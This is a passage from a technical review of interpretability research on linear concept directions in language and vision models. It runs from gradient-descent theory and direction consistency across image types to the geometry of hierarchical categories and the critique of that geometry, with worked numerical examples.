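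Their first result resembles the co-occurrence proofs for word vectors. If the odds of female versus male are the same in every context that doesn't specify gender, the differences between male and female words are parallel, apart from components that those contexts don't determine. Real text rarely meets this condition, so their second result relies on gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error.

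Some contexts do fix gender and make words of the wrong gender impossible. The softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Let $f_1$ be a context vector that requires a female word, $f_0$ one that requires a male word, and $\Delta$ the difference between "queen" and "king". The error to reduce is

$$e^{-\Delta\cdot f_1}+e^{\Delta\cdot f_0}$$

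Suppose $f_1=(1,1)$ and $f_0=(-1,1)$, and write $\Delta=(p,q)$. The error is then $e^{-p}(e^{q}+e^{-q})$. Gradient descent makes $p$ grow without limit and moves $q$ toward zero. If "queen" minus "king" starts at $(0,2)$ and "woman" minus "man" starts at $(0,-2)$, they point in opposite directions at first, but both turn toward $(1,0)$ and end up parallel because they are trained on the same contexts.

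Jiang and colleagues prove this for a part of the training problem in which the context vectors stay fixed and only one concept matters. If the context vectors also change, the proof requires all the vectors to start out perpendicular and equally long, and the context differences then line up with the word differences too. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1. In LLaMA-2, context differences matched word differences better for the same concept than for different ones, but much less closely than in the simulations. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theory covers only the last layer. It also describes the limit of endless training, in which every concept becomes linear, so it does not explain why a linear map works for capitals but not for CEOs. Rare words may stay further from that limit because training adjusts them less often, which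 would fit the frequency results, but the theory gives no threshold.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how parallel the differences are at every moment of training. Their exact solution requires stronger simplifications. The data have two concepts with two values each, such as shape (square or circle) and color (red or blue), in a symmetric arrangement. The network is linear, it minimizes squared error instead of predicting words through a softmax, and its last layer is always the best possible for the current representation.

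Let $a$ be the part of the average vectors that depends only on shape, and $c$ the part that depends on the particular combination of shape and color. The difference between square and circle is $2(a+c)$ for red objects and $2(a-c)$ for blue ones. If $a$ and $c$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these differences is

$$\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|a\|^2}$$

At the end of training, $\nu$ in the representation is the square root of the product of $\nu$ in the inputs and $\nu$ in the targets (the outputs the network has to learn). If $\nu$ is $1$ in the inputs and $1/9$ in the targets, it is $1/3$ in the trained representation. The cosine between the differences is then 0 in the inputs, 0.8 in the targets and 0.5 in the trained representation. The differences become perfectly parallel only if $\nu$ is zero in the inputs or the targets, so the data can keep them from becoming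 parallel however long training lasts, unlike in the theory of Jiang and colleagues.

More layers help if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. With three hidden layers instead of one, the cosine in the last hidden layer rises from 0.5 to 0.68. Small starting weights can keep the differences almost parallel for a long time before their cosine settles at a lower value, so the same network could pass a test for a shared direction midway through training and do worse at the end.

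Yang and colleagues also prove that two common kinds of nonlinear step weaken the alignment in very wide networks. They tested this in practice by removing the nonlinear step from one feed-forward network in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google. The differences became more parallel for all 18 language pairs they tested, such as English and Spanish. Linear probes also transferred as well or better for 17 of the 18 pairs, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

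## The same change in different kinds of image

Yang and colleagues calculated that the change from square to circle can have one direction for red objects and another for blue ones. Real pictures differ in much more than color. A handwritten 3, a hand with three raised fingers and a picture of three spheres share almost no pixels, so an image encoder (a network that turns an image into a vector) could represent the change from two to three differently for each. In text, by contrast, "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" both contain the character 3. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 encoders on this change and nine others, such as clean to dirty in pictures of carpets and kitchens.

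### Defining a concept with example pictures

Few pairs of photographs differ only in whether something is striped. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore defined a concept by a set of examples. They trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of striped things from random other pictures, using the vectors that an image classifier produced for them at one layer. The "concept activation vector" $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points toward the striped side.

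To find out whether stripes matter for recognizing zebras, they computed how fast the network's zebra score $h$ rises when the representation moves a little way along $v$:

$$S=\nabla h\cdot v$$

For example, if the gradient is (2, −1) and $v=(0.6, 0.8)$, then $S$ is 0.4, so a small step toward "striped" makes "zebra" more likely. The final measure is the share of zebra pictures with a positive $S$.

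Training on any two sets of pictures produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and kept a concept only if its average share differed significantly from one half. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, this test eliminated a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in zebras.

The vector still depends on the examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because pictures of CEOs contain suits. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that classifiers tend to capture such accidental correlations, and considers using the difference between class averages instead, which is more robust to noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the vector also changes with the choice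 of random pictures and with randomness in the classifier's training. A "dirty" vector made from pictures of carpets may likewise partly represent carpets, and only a test on other kinds of picture can show whether it does.

### Direction consistency

Sonthalia and colleagues estimate a separate direction for each ordered pair of values. The directions for "two to three" and "three to four" can therefore differ, and the numbers may lie along a curve. For "two to three", they use handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-generated spheres, with 100 images of each number in each type.

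Two handwritten digits also differ in slant and stroke width, so exact counterfactual pairs are not available. As an approximation, the method pairs every 2 with a different 3 of the same image type, choosing the pairing that makes the total distance between partners as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\sum_k\|e_k-e'_{\pi(k)}\|$$

Here $e_k$ is the vector of a 2 and $e'_{\pi(k)}$ that of its partner. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between them. The "direction consistency" of image type $S$ is the average cosine between each difference and the mean of all the others:

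$$DC(S)=\frac1n\sum_k\cos\Big(\Delta_k,\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne k}\Delta_j\Big)$$

Each difference is compared with an average that excludes it, as in the test on word pairs in LLaMA-2. A difference that points the opposite way from that average counts as negative.

Suppose three pairs of handwritten digits have the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0):

| Held-out difference | Average of the other two | Cosine |
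|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, −0.5) | 0.76 |
| (2, −1) | (2, 0.5) | 0.76 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.00 |

The direction consistency is 0.84. If three pairs of finger pictures have the differences (1, 2), (−1, 2) and (0, 2), their direction consistency is also 0.84.

The version across image types computes the cosine between the average difference from one type and each difference from another. The average for digits is (2, 0). Its cosines with the finger differences are 0.45, −0.45 and 0, which average to zero. Each type has a consistent direction, but the direction from digits does not work for fingers. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern "fragmented linearity".

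The baseline replaces the matched differences with differences between images drawn at random from all the types. A one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, tests whether the matched pairs score higher. With $m$ image types there are $m^2$ tests, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to $0.05/m^2$, or about 0.003 for four types. The fragmentation score is the share of the $m(m-1)$ comparisons between different types in which the matched pairs do not score significantly higher. It is 0 if every direction carries over to every other type and 1 if none does.

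### Results for ten changes

The table gives the percentage of tests, over all 46 encoders, in which consistency was significantly above the baseline. The last column gives the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between encoders' average consistency within types and their average consistency across types.

| Change | Within a type | Across types | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.89 |
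| Young → old | 100.0 | 94.6 | 0.53 |
| Foggy → sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 | 0.77 |
| Ancient → modern | 100.0 | 81.7 | 0.57 |
| Bright → dark | 99.5 | 77.2 | 0.79 |
| Ripe → unripe | 100.0 | 68.5 | 0.38 |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 | 0.59 |
| Two → three | 100.0 | 46.9 | 0.68 |
| Cooked → raw | 97.8 | 44.7 | 0.51 |
| Dry → wet | 97.8 | 18.3 | 0.52 |

Nearly every encoder has a consistent direction for every change within a single image type. Across types, some changes have a consistent direction almost always, and others less than one time in five. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the more consistent changes keep the same visual cue across types. For example, a horse has much the same outline in a photograph and a sketch, and old skin is wrinkled on both faces and hands, but three fingers and a written 3 share no such cue.

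The percentages for different changes are not strictly comparable. Counting had 100 images per number and type, while the attributes from clean–dirty to foggy–sunny had 30 per value and type. Some attributes also had up to ten image types, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0005. A failed test for dry → wet may therefore reflect a small sample, but sample size is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 18 percent for dry → wet and 82 percent for ancient → modern, which comes from the same collection of photographs.

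### How the encoder was trained

Training method makes a large difference. Sonthalia and colleagues give detailed results for five encoders. One learned from labeled images, MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and DINOv3 learned from images without labels. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions. The second column gives the averages of the scores for the four image types.

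| Encoder | Two → three: average within types | Two → three: significant across types | Clean → dirty: significant across types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.50 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| MAE | 0.58 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| DINOv3 | 0.54 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| CLIP | 0.66 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| SigLIP | 0.74 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Captions are a plausible explanation, since the word "three" can describe both fingers and spheres. But the encoders also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions.

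A statistically significant score can also be very small. The supervised encoder's four significant scores across types are only 0.03 to 0.05. In 1,024 dimensions, the width of a large vision transformer, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, and a test on 100 pairs can detect an average that small. SigLIP's score of 0.54 from dots to spheres is far too large to come from this kind of chance alignment.

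A score across types combines two quantities. Let $\bar u$ be the average of the differences in the target type after scaling each to length 1, and let $v$ be the average difference from the source type. The score is exactly

$$\|\bar u\|\,\cos(\bar u, v)$$

If there are many differences of about equal length, $\|\bar u\|$ is close to the target type's own direction consistency. Dividing the score across types by the score within the target type therefore estimates the cosine between the two average directions. For SigLIP, dots to spheres gives 0.54/0.77 = 0.70, and spheres to dots gives 0.49/0.68 = 0.72. The two estimates should agree, and they nearly do. They correspond to an angle of about 45 degrees between the average directions.

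In the last column of the earlier table, a $\tau$ of 0.68 for two → three means that in about 84 percent of pairs of encoders, the one with higher consistency within types also has higher consistency across types. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the score within the target type is a factor in the score across types. But the average directions themselves are also closer in the encoders with more consistent differences. From dots to fingers, the estimated cosine between them is 0.07 for the supervised encoder, 0.15 for CLIP and 0.33 for SigLIP. Sonthalia and colleagues compare the trend to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the proposal that models are converging on a common representation of the world, but they do not claim that one kind of consistency causes the other.

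MAE is an exception. By the same estimate, its clean → dirty directions for kitchens and for rooms have a cosine of about 0.88, compared with roughly 0.4 for CLIP. MAE was trained without captions, so this direction may reflect clutter or texture more than an abstract idea of dirtiness. High consistency across image types shows that the same change in the vectors recurs, but establishing what that change represents requires much more tightly controlled pictures.

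### Could the matching create the alignment?

Pairing each image with a near neighbor favors small differences, which could raise the scores. Suppose two images of the digit 2 have the vectors (0, 0) and (0, 10), two images of the digit 3 have (1, 0) and (1, 10), and the second coordinate is stroke width. Pairing the nearest images gives the differences (1, 0) and (1, 0), which have a cosine of 1. The other pairing gives (1, 10) and (1, −10), which have a cosine of −0.98. As with male and female words, the average difference is the same however the images are paired, so pairing near neighbors cannot change the estimated direction. It can, however, make the individual differences align much more closely with that direction.

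Matching neighbors is desirable if it removes irrelevant variation such as stroke width, but it can also exaggerate a difference that arises by chance. For example, suppose six pictures of the same digit lie at 0 to 5 on a line and are split into one group at 0, 2 and 4 and another at 1, 3 and 5. Matching neighbors gives three differences of exactly 1, which is a perfect score even though there is no real change between the groups. Pairing them in reverse order gives 5, 1 and −3. The effect is probably much weaker in a thousand dimensions, where even the nearest image differs in many other ways. The random baseline does not measure it because its pairs are unmatched.

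To see what scores arise by chance, one could run a permutation test by repeatedly shuffling the labels "2" and "3" within each image type, matching the images again and recomputing the score. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used a test of this kind on sentences. They labeled each sentence with the concepts it mentions, such as location and genre, and gave each concept a vector so that the sum of a sentence's concept vectors approximated the sentence's own vector. They then predicted the average vector for a combination of concepts that they had left out, and repeated the procedure with the concept labels shuffled.

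| Model | Cosine with true vector | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| BERT, 20,000 training steps | 0.879 | 0.772 |

The untrained network has the highest cosine and the least structure. Its vectors all point in nearly the same direction, so almost any prediction is close to the true vector. Training lowers the cosine but creates a gap between the cosines for true and shuffled labels, and this gap is the evidence that the concepts matter.

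For the image encoders, matching is a more serious concern within image types than across them. Across types, the pairing does not affect the direction taken from the source type. Shorter differences in the target type can raise a score that is already positive, but they cannot make unrelated average directions agree.

### Using a direction on another image type

Sonthalia and colleagues also used the directions as linear probes, and this test avoids the problem of matching altogether because it uses only the average difference. They took the direction from one image type, such as spheres, and used it to classify images of another, such as fingers. Let $v$ be the direction and $\hat\mu$ an estimate of the midpoint between the two classes in the new type. An image with vector $h$ counts as a 3 if

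$$(h-\hat\mu)\cdot v>0$$

Encoders with more consistent directions across types tended to have more accurate probes of this kind. The rank correlations were 0.77 for two → three, 0.66 for clean → dirty and 0.53 for foggy → sunny. These correlations are the best evidence that the scores measure something useful about the concepts.

A shared direction does not determine where the boundary between classes lies, so the midpoint still has to be set using five labeled images per class from the new type of image.

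A direction can also fail to transfer for more than one reason. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) examines spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another, in ten encoders. Directions from one set of image families classified photographs from another at chance, with an average accuracy of 0.498. But these directions had already failed on held-out images of their own families, so the result does not show whether two kinds of image share a direction. The encoders studied by Sonthalia and colleagues nearly always pass this check, so their failures across types are more informative.

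*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) finds that emotion vectors from text relate to one another in much the same way as those from images, and that both sets have similar effects on a model's output. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) first checks that vectors work in the medium they came from, then applies them unchanged to the other. With one vector for camera position, a model completed "The shot was taken from" with "below" 89 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent without the vector and 1 percent with it reversed. Random vectors of the same size had little effect.

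### Adding concepts together

A stronger claim than a shared direction is that vectors for separate concepts add up. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, tested it on CLIP's vectors for captions. In an additive representation, the vector for "a green bike" is

$$u_0+u_{\text{green}}+u_{\text{bike}}$$

where $u_0$ is the average of all the captions. Going from "bike" to "house" then adds the same vector whatever the color, which is a fixed shift. If every color appears with every object, the best estimate of $u_{\text{green}}$ is the average of all captions containing "green", minus $u_0$. Trager and colleagues call such vectors "ideal words". They differ from the vector for the actual word because they average over its contexts. "Green house" can suggest a glass building for plants, but the average over several objects mostly reflects the color.

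In CLIP, the logarithm of a caption's probability given an image is the dot product of their vectors plus a term that depends only on the image. Adding vectors therefore corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If the image vectors span the space, each caption's vector is exactly the sum of a color vector and an object vector if and only if color and object are independent given any image.

Real captions are only approximately additive, but the approximation is useful. On MIT-States, the photograph collection Sonthalia and colleagues use for their attributes, replacing 28,175 caption vectors with 360 ideal words raised the accuracy of naming both attribute and object from 7.7 to 11.5 percent. On a collection of shoe pictures, accuracy fell from 12.4 to 10.8 percent. These experiments mainly concern CLIP's text vectors. In *Not Only Text*, Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) found additive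 structure in CLIP's image vectors too. They classified combinations better with a method that accounts for the curved geometry of the space than with one that assumes the space is flat.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a reason to want this structure in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Suppose linear probes for shape and color must work on every combination, including those missing from their training data, and must give the same probabilities whichever valid set of combinations they learned from. For concepts with two values and probes trained by gradient descent, they prove that the vectors must be additive and that the differences for separate concepts must be perpendicular. Roughly, changing the color must not alter the shape probe's score, so the color difference must be perpendicular to the probe's weights. Training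 makes those weights parallel to the shape difference, so the color and shape differences are perpendicular too.

Existing encoders meet these conditions only partly. Sums of concept vectors accounted for about 40 to 60 percent of the relevant variance, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. Differences for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 for different concepts. In an untrained encoder, the similarity between different concepts was 0.32. Encoders with a better additive fit classified unseen combinations more accurately. Most of these tests varied objects within one controlled collection of images, so they resemble the tests within an image type more than the step from fingers to spheres.

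### Replacing part of a representation

Concepts can also be edited in models that generate images. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, worked with Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits a text prompt. At each step, the model estimates how to change the current picture $y$ to make it more probable given the prompt $x$. This estimate is the "score":

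$$s[x](y)=\nabla_y\log p(y\mid x)$$

Wang and colleagues treat a concept as a subspace of these vectors, spanned by the differences between the scores for prompts that vary only in that concept. As with Othello squares, a concept with $L$ values needs at most $L-1$ dimensions. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, the edited score is

$$s_{\text{edit}}=(I-P)\,s[x_{\text{old}}]+P\,s[x_{\text{new}}]$$

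For example, if the concept lies along the first coordinate and the old and new scores are (2, 3) and (−1, 7), the edited score is (−1, 3). This is the same operation as the swaps in the sentiment experiments, but with a subspace instead of a single direction.

One test of the method used 49 unlikely combinations of content and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters chose the method's pictures as the most faithful 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for an ordinary prompt and 16 percent for adding the style's score without projection. In the remaining cases, they rejected all three.

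The theory requires a picture to divide into parts that each depend on only one of the concepts. The probability is then a product, so its logarithm is a sum and the score splits into one piece per concept. Wang and colleagues call this "causal separability", but the condition is stricter than the one Park and colleagues use for words. Sex and species are separable in Park and colleagues' sense, because both deer and people can be male or female, but not in pictures, because male deer have antlers and men do not. When Wang and colleagues computed a sex direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", it failed to turn a portrait of a nurse into one of a male nurse.

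## Animals and plants: categories with many values

Translating "ami" from French into German gives "Freund", and translating "Freund" into Spanish gives "amigo". The two changes together must equal the direct change from French to Spanish, because the German word cancels:

$$(\text{Freund}-\text{ami})+(\text{amigo}-\text{Freund})=\text{amigo}-\text{ami}$$

Directions for changes among several values are therefore not independent. Four languages form six pairs, but all six changes can be computed from the three changes from French to the other languages. In general, $k$ values have at most $k-1$ independent differences, as with the values of an Othello square.

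A shared direction is a stronger claim for three values than for two. Suppose that French→German, German→Spanish and French→Spanish have the shared directions $u$, $v$ and $w$. For each word, the lengths of the three changes must satisfy

$$\alpha u+\beta v=\gamma w$$

If $u$ and $v$ are not parallel, this equation fixes the ratios of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Each word's three translations then form a triangle, and these triangles all have the same shape and orientation, differing only in size. With only two values, the length of each difference can vary freely.

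Plots in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) show three languages as a triangle and four as a tetrahedron. The shapes alone are weak evidence, since any three points not on one line form a triangle. But the shapes are also roughly perpendicular to the direction for the whole language family, such as Germanic, which fits the theory of categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025).

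### A feature with no opposite

The definition based on counterfactual pairs requires words that differ only in the concept, as "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. It does not cover "is an animal", because no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Park and colleagues call "is an animal" a binary feature, and they define such a feature by the effect of adding its vector to a context.

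Each attribute has a set of tokens. One attribute is "subordinate" to another if its set lies inside the other's, so mammal is subordinate to animal. The contrast between "dog" and "cat" is subordinate to both. A vector represents the animal feature if adding any positive multiple of it to a context vector has three effects:

- Words for animals become more likely.
- Causally separable concepts, such as language, do not change.
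- Subordinate concepts, such as mammal versus bird, do not change.

The third condition is new. Without it, a vector that raised the probability of "dog" much more than that of "eagle" would count as an animal vector, although it would partly represent mammals.

This condition also gives the vector a length. Let $u$ be the animal direction scaled to length 1, and let $g(y)$ be the output vector of token $y$, in coordinates where the ordinary dot product is the causal inner product. Adding $u$ to the context changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by

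$$u\cdot\big(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{cat})\big)$$

The change must be zero because the contrast is subordinate to animal, so "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with $u$. The same argument works for any two animals, and for any two words that are not animals, such as "car" and "flower". The odds of "dog" against "car" must rise, so the value for animals is higher than the value for other words by some amount $b>0$. Moving the origin changes no probabilities, and a suitable move sets the lower value to zero:

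$$u\cdot g(y)=\begin{cases}b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Park and colleagues represent the feature by the vector $\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}=b\,u$. The projection of every animal word onto this vector is then exactly $b\,u$, so "cat" and "dog" count equally as animals. They expect training to produce this only approximately, with values clustered tightly around $b$ for animal words and 0 for other words.

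All features have to share one origin. Each feature imposes one linear equation on it, so in $d$ dimensions, $d$ features with linearly independent directions determine the origin completely. In practice, Park and colleagues use the average output vector as the origin, which is reasonable because most words lack any given attribute.

### Differences and corners

An invented space with three groups of words meets these conditions. Words in the same group would differ in further coordinates.

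| Words | Output vector | Dot product with animal (2, 0) | With mammal (2, 2) | With bird (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| eagle, owl | (2, −2) | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| car, flower | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For members of a category, the dot product equals the squared length of the category's vector. For all other words it is zero.

Subtracting feature vectors is meaningful because they have definite lengths, whereas the difference between two directions depends on the lengths chosen for them. The change from mammal to bird is $(2,-2)-(2,2)=(0,-4)$. Its dot product is −8 with mammals, 8 with birds and 0 with the other words, so adding it to a context favors birds over mammals and does not change the odds of "car" against "flower".

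Park and colleagues represent a concept with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, as the polytope whose corners are the values' vectors. This definition accepts any list of values, even unrelated ones such as {dog, sandwich, running}. They also prove that if the values are mutually exclusive and the model can set their probabilities freely, the vectors must form a simplex, meaning that no corner lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional space through the others.

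To see why, suppose French is at (0, 0), German at (2, 0) and Spanish at (1, 2), and all three start with equal probability. Adding (0, 1) to the context raises the score of Spanish by 2 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, so the probability of Spanish rises to 79 percent while French and German stay equally likely. If the languages were at 0, 1 and 3 on a single line, every move that affected Spanish would also change the odds between French and German, so a model could not produce all combinations of probabilities. Negative, neutral and positive sentiment can share one line only because a model may never need some combinations, such as a high chance of both extremes and a low chance of neutral.

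### Why a hierarchy should have right angles

The central prediction concerns a category and its parent:

$$\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp \bar\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}$$

In the table, these vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2). To prove the general case, Park and colleagues take the dot product of the difference on the right with each word's vector. The result is one value for all mammals, another for all other animals, and zero for everything else. Adding the difference therefore changes only whether an animal is a mammal. That contrast is subordinate to animal, so adding the animal vector must not affect it, which in these coordinates means that the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference.

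The animal vector is perpendicular to mammal − animal and to bird − animal, so it is also perpendicular to their difference, bird − mammal. It also follows that the change from plant to animal is perpendicular to the change from mammal to bird.

For a chain such as organism, animal, mammal, the proof uses the Pythagorean theorem. Write $o$, $a$ and $m$ for the three vectors. Each is perpendicular to the step from it to a narrower category, so

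$$\|a-o\|^2+\|m-a\|^2=(\|a\|^2-\|o\|^2)+(\|m\|^2-\|a\|^2)=\|m-o\|^2$$

The two steps are therefore perpendicular. A mammal's vector is the sum of the organism vector, a step from organism to animal, and a step from animal to mammal, all at right angles to each other. Park and colleagues suggest that tools for finding interpretable directions should look for these steps, because the vectors for animal, mammal and bird overlap and are hard to tell apart.

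They also expect the vectors for mammal and bird to be similar, since both contain the animal vector. The exact theory does not support this. In the table, (2, 2) and (2, −2) are perpendicular, and this is no accident. Dividing a feature vector by its squared length gives a probe that outputs 1 for members and 0 for other words. If mammals and birds are the only animals, and the output vectors span the space, the two probes must add up to the animal probe:

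$$\frac{\bar\ell_{\text{mammal}}}{\|\bar\ell_{\text{mammal}}\|^2}+\frac{\bar\ell_{\text{bird}}}{\|\bar\ell_{\text{bird}}\|^2}=\frac{\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}}{\|\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2}$$

The dot product of the mammal vector with the first term is 1. Its dot product with the right-hand side is also 1, because animal is at a right angle to mammal − animal. The dot product of the mammal and bird vectors must therefore be zero. In real models, however, sibling categories have similar vectors, which suggests that the models only approximate the theory.

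### Tests on Gemma's vocabulary

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. They kept every category with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, which has 256,000 tokens. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. The word lists include plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms.

For each category, they looked for a direction along which the members have a high average and little spread:

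$$\tilde g_w\ \propto\ \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]$$

Here $g_w$ is the vector of a random member, and the members' average projection sets the length. Most categories have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so the covariance needs a correction before one can invert it.

They estimated each vector from 70 percent of a category's words and tested it on the other 30 percent. The test words' projections onto the vector, divided by its length, were near 1, as predicted, and those of random words were near 0. As a control, they shuffled the output vectors among the words and repeated the procedure, and the test words' projections fell to near 0. Verbs gave similar results, as did nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

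This is good evidence that the words in most categories share a component. But the test is probably easier than it looks, because the lists contain "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" as separate entries, so a test word may be a close variant of a training word.

A further experiment scaled the change between two parent categories to length 1 and added it to the context. The table shows the average change in log odds between pairs of words, with the standard deviation across pairs.

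| Vector added | Effect on its own word pairs | Pairs from a lower level | Effect on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The first vector multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word barely change on average. The theory requires no change for any reptile-mammal pair, but individual pairs do change, with a standard deviation of 1.22 in the log odds, or a factor of 3.4 in either direction.

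An unrelated vector would produce about the same spread. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so adding a random vector of length 1 typically changes the log odds between two random words by $\sqrt2$, or 1.4. The plant ⇒ animal vector thus has no systematic effect on mammals versus reptiles, but the same would be true of most other vectors. The large effects in the second column are partly due to fitting, because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors for this table from all the words. The experiment involves no generated text, since the change in log odds depends only on the word vectors and is the same in every context.

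### Nonsense categories with the same shape

Golechha, Nandi and co-authors objected in 2024 that these shapes appear almost everywhere after whitening. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects, and the plots still showed right angles and simplices. Plots for animal categories also showed them when Gemma's output vectors were replaced with random, untrained ones. In a plot of emotions, words for joy and words for sadness looked perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

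Their explanation starts with a vocabulary of six letters whose vectors are exactly perpendicular and have length 1. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and *d*, *e* and *f* "rubes", and let *a* be the only "lant" among the bleggs. If the average of its members represents each category, then

$$\text{blegg}=\tfrac13(a+b+c),\qquad \text{lant}=a$$

The dot product of blegg with lant is 1/3, and so is the dot product of blegg with itself. Therefore

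$$\text{blegg}\cdot(\text{lant}-\text{blegg})=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$$

The invented hierarchy has the predicted right angle. Golechha and co-authors add the letters instead of averaging them, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 rather than 0, but averaging fixes the argument. The blegg vector also satisfies the theorem about lengths, since its dot product is 1/3 with every blegg and 0 with every rube.

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which is enough for the argument to hold approximately.

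Park replied that the emotion plot did not use a vector for joy. Estimating one from the same word lists gave a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. Some contexts make both joyful and sad words more likely, so the theory does not require joy and sadness to be opposites. Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the published version has several.

The most informative baseline reduces the overlap between word lists, because the right angle in the letter example depends on the lant also being one of the bleggs in the average. Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70 percent of the words for each category. The cosine between parent and child − parent stayed close to 0 with real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with shuffled ones.

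A short calculation reproduces the second number. Let a parent have $N$ words with perpendicular vectors of length 1. With separate samples, the expected dot product of the parent's average with the child's is still $1/N$, but the parent's squared length is now $1/(0.7N)$. The difference is

$$\frac1N-\frac1{0.7N}=-\frac{0.43}{N}$$

For a child with a third of the parent's words, this gives a cosine of −0.19.

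Real animal words avoid the problem because they share a component, which a sample of 70 percent captures almost as well as the full list. The control therefore separates real categories from nonsense ones, but it mainly detects this shared component and provides less evidence about the right angle itself. If categories do not overlap, a parent's average is the weighted average of its children's averages. The dot products between the parent and the differences child − parent then average to zero with the same weights, whatever the words are. Only how close each individual dot product is to zero carries information about hierarchy.

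Another baseline replaces each parent with a random category, and the cosine moves far from 0. Lee and colleagues point out in a footnote that this is largely trivial. A child's vector $c$ is nearly perpendicular to a random category's vector $r$, so

$$(c-r)\cdot r\approx-\|r\|^2$$

which cannot be zero. If both vectors have the same length, the cosine is about −0.71 for any unrelated categories.

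When Park and colleagues centered the vectors but did not whiten them, the cosines between parent and child − parent were no longer close to 0. Whether this supports the causal inner product or the objection depends on whether there were independent reasons to whiten.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Even if the geometry is real, it may not come from anything specific to language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the co-occurrence explanation of word analogies to hierarchies. In English Wikipedia, two words appear together more often the closer they are in WordNet. A measure similar to PMI falls to about 29 percent of its previous value with each additional step between them.

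In word2vec-style models, such a table of similarities determines the main directions of variation. Take four words, flower, tree, bird and fish, and suppose that each has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its sibling and 0.2 with the other two. The directions of variation are then:

| Pattern over flower, tree, bird, fish | Strength |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 |
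| (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

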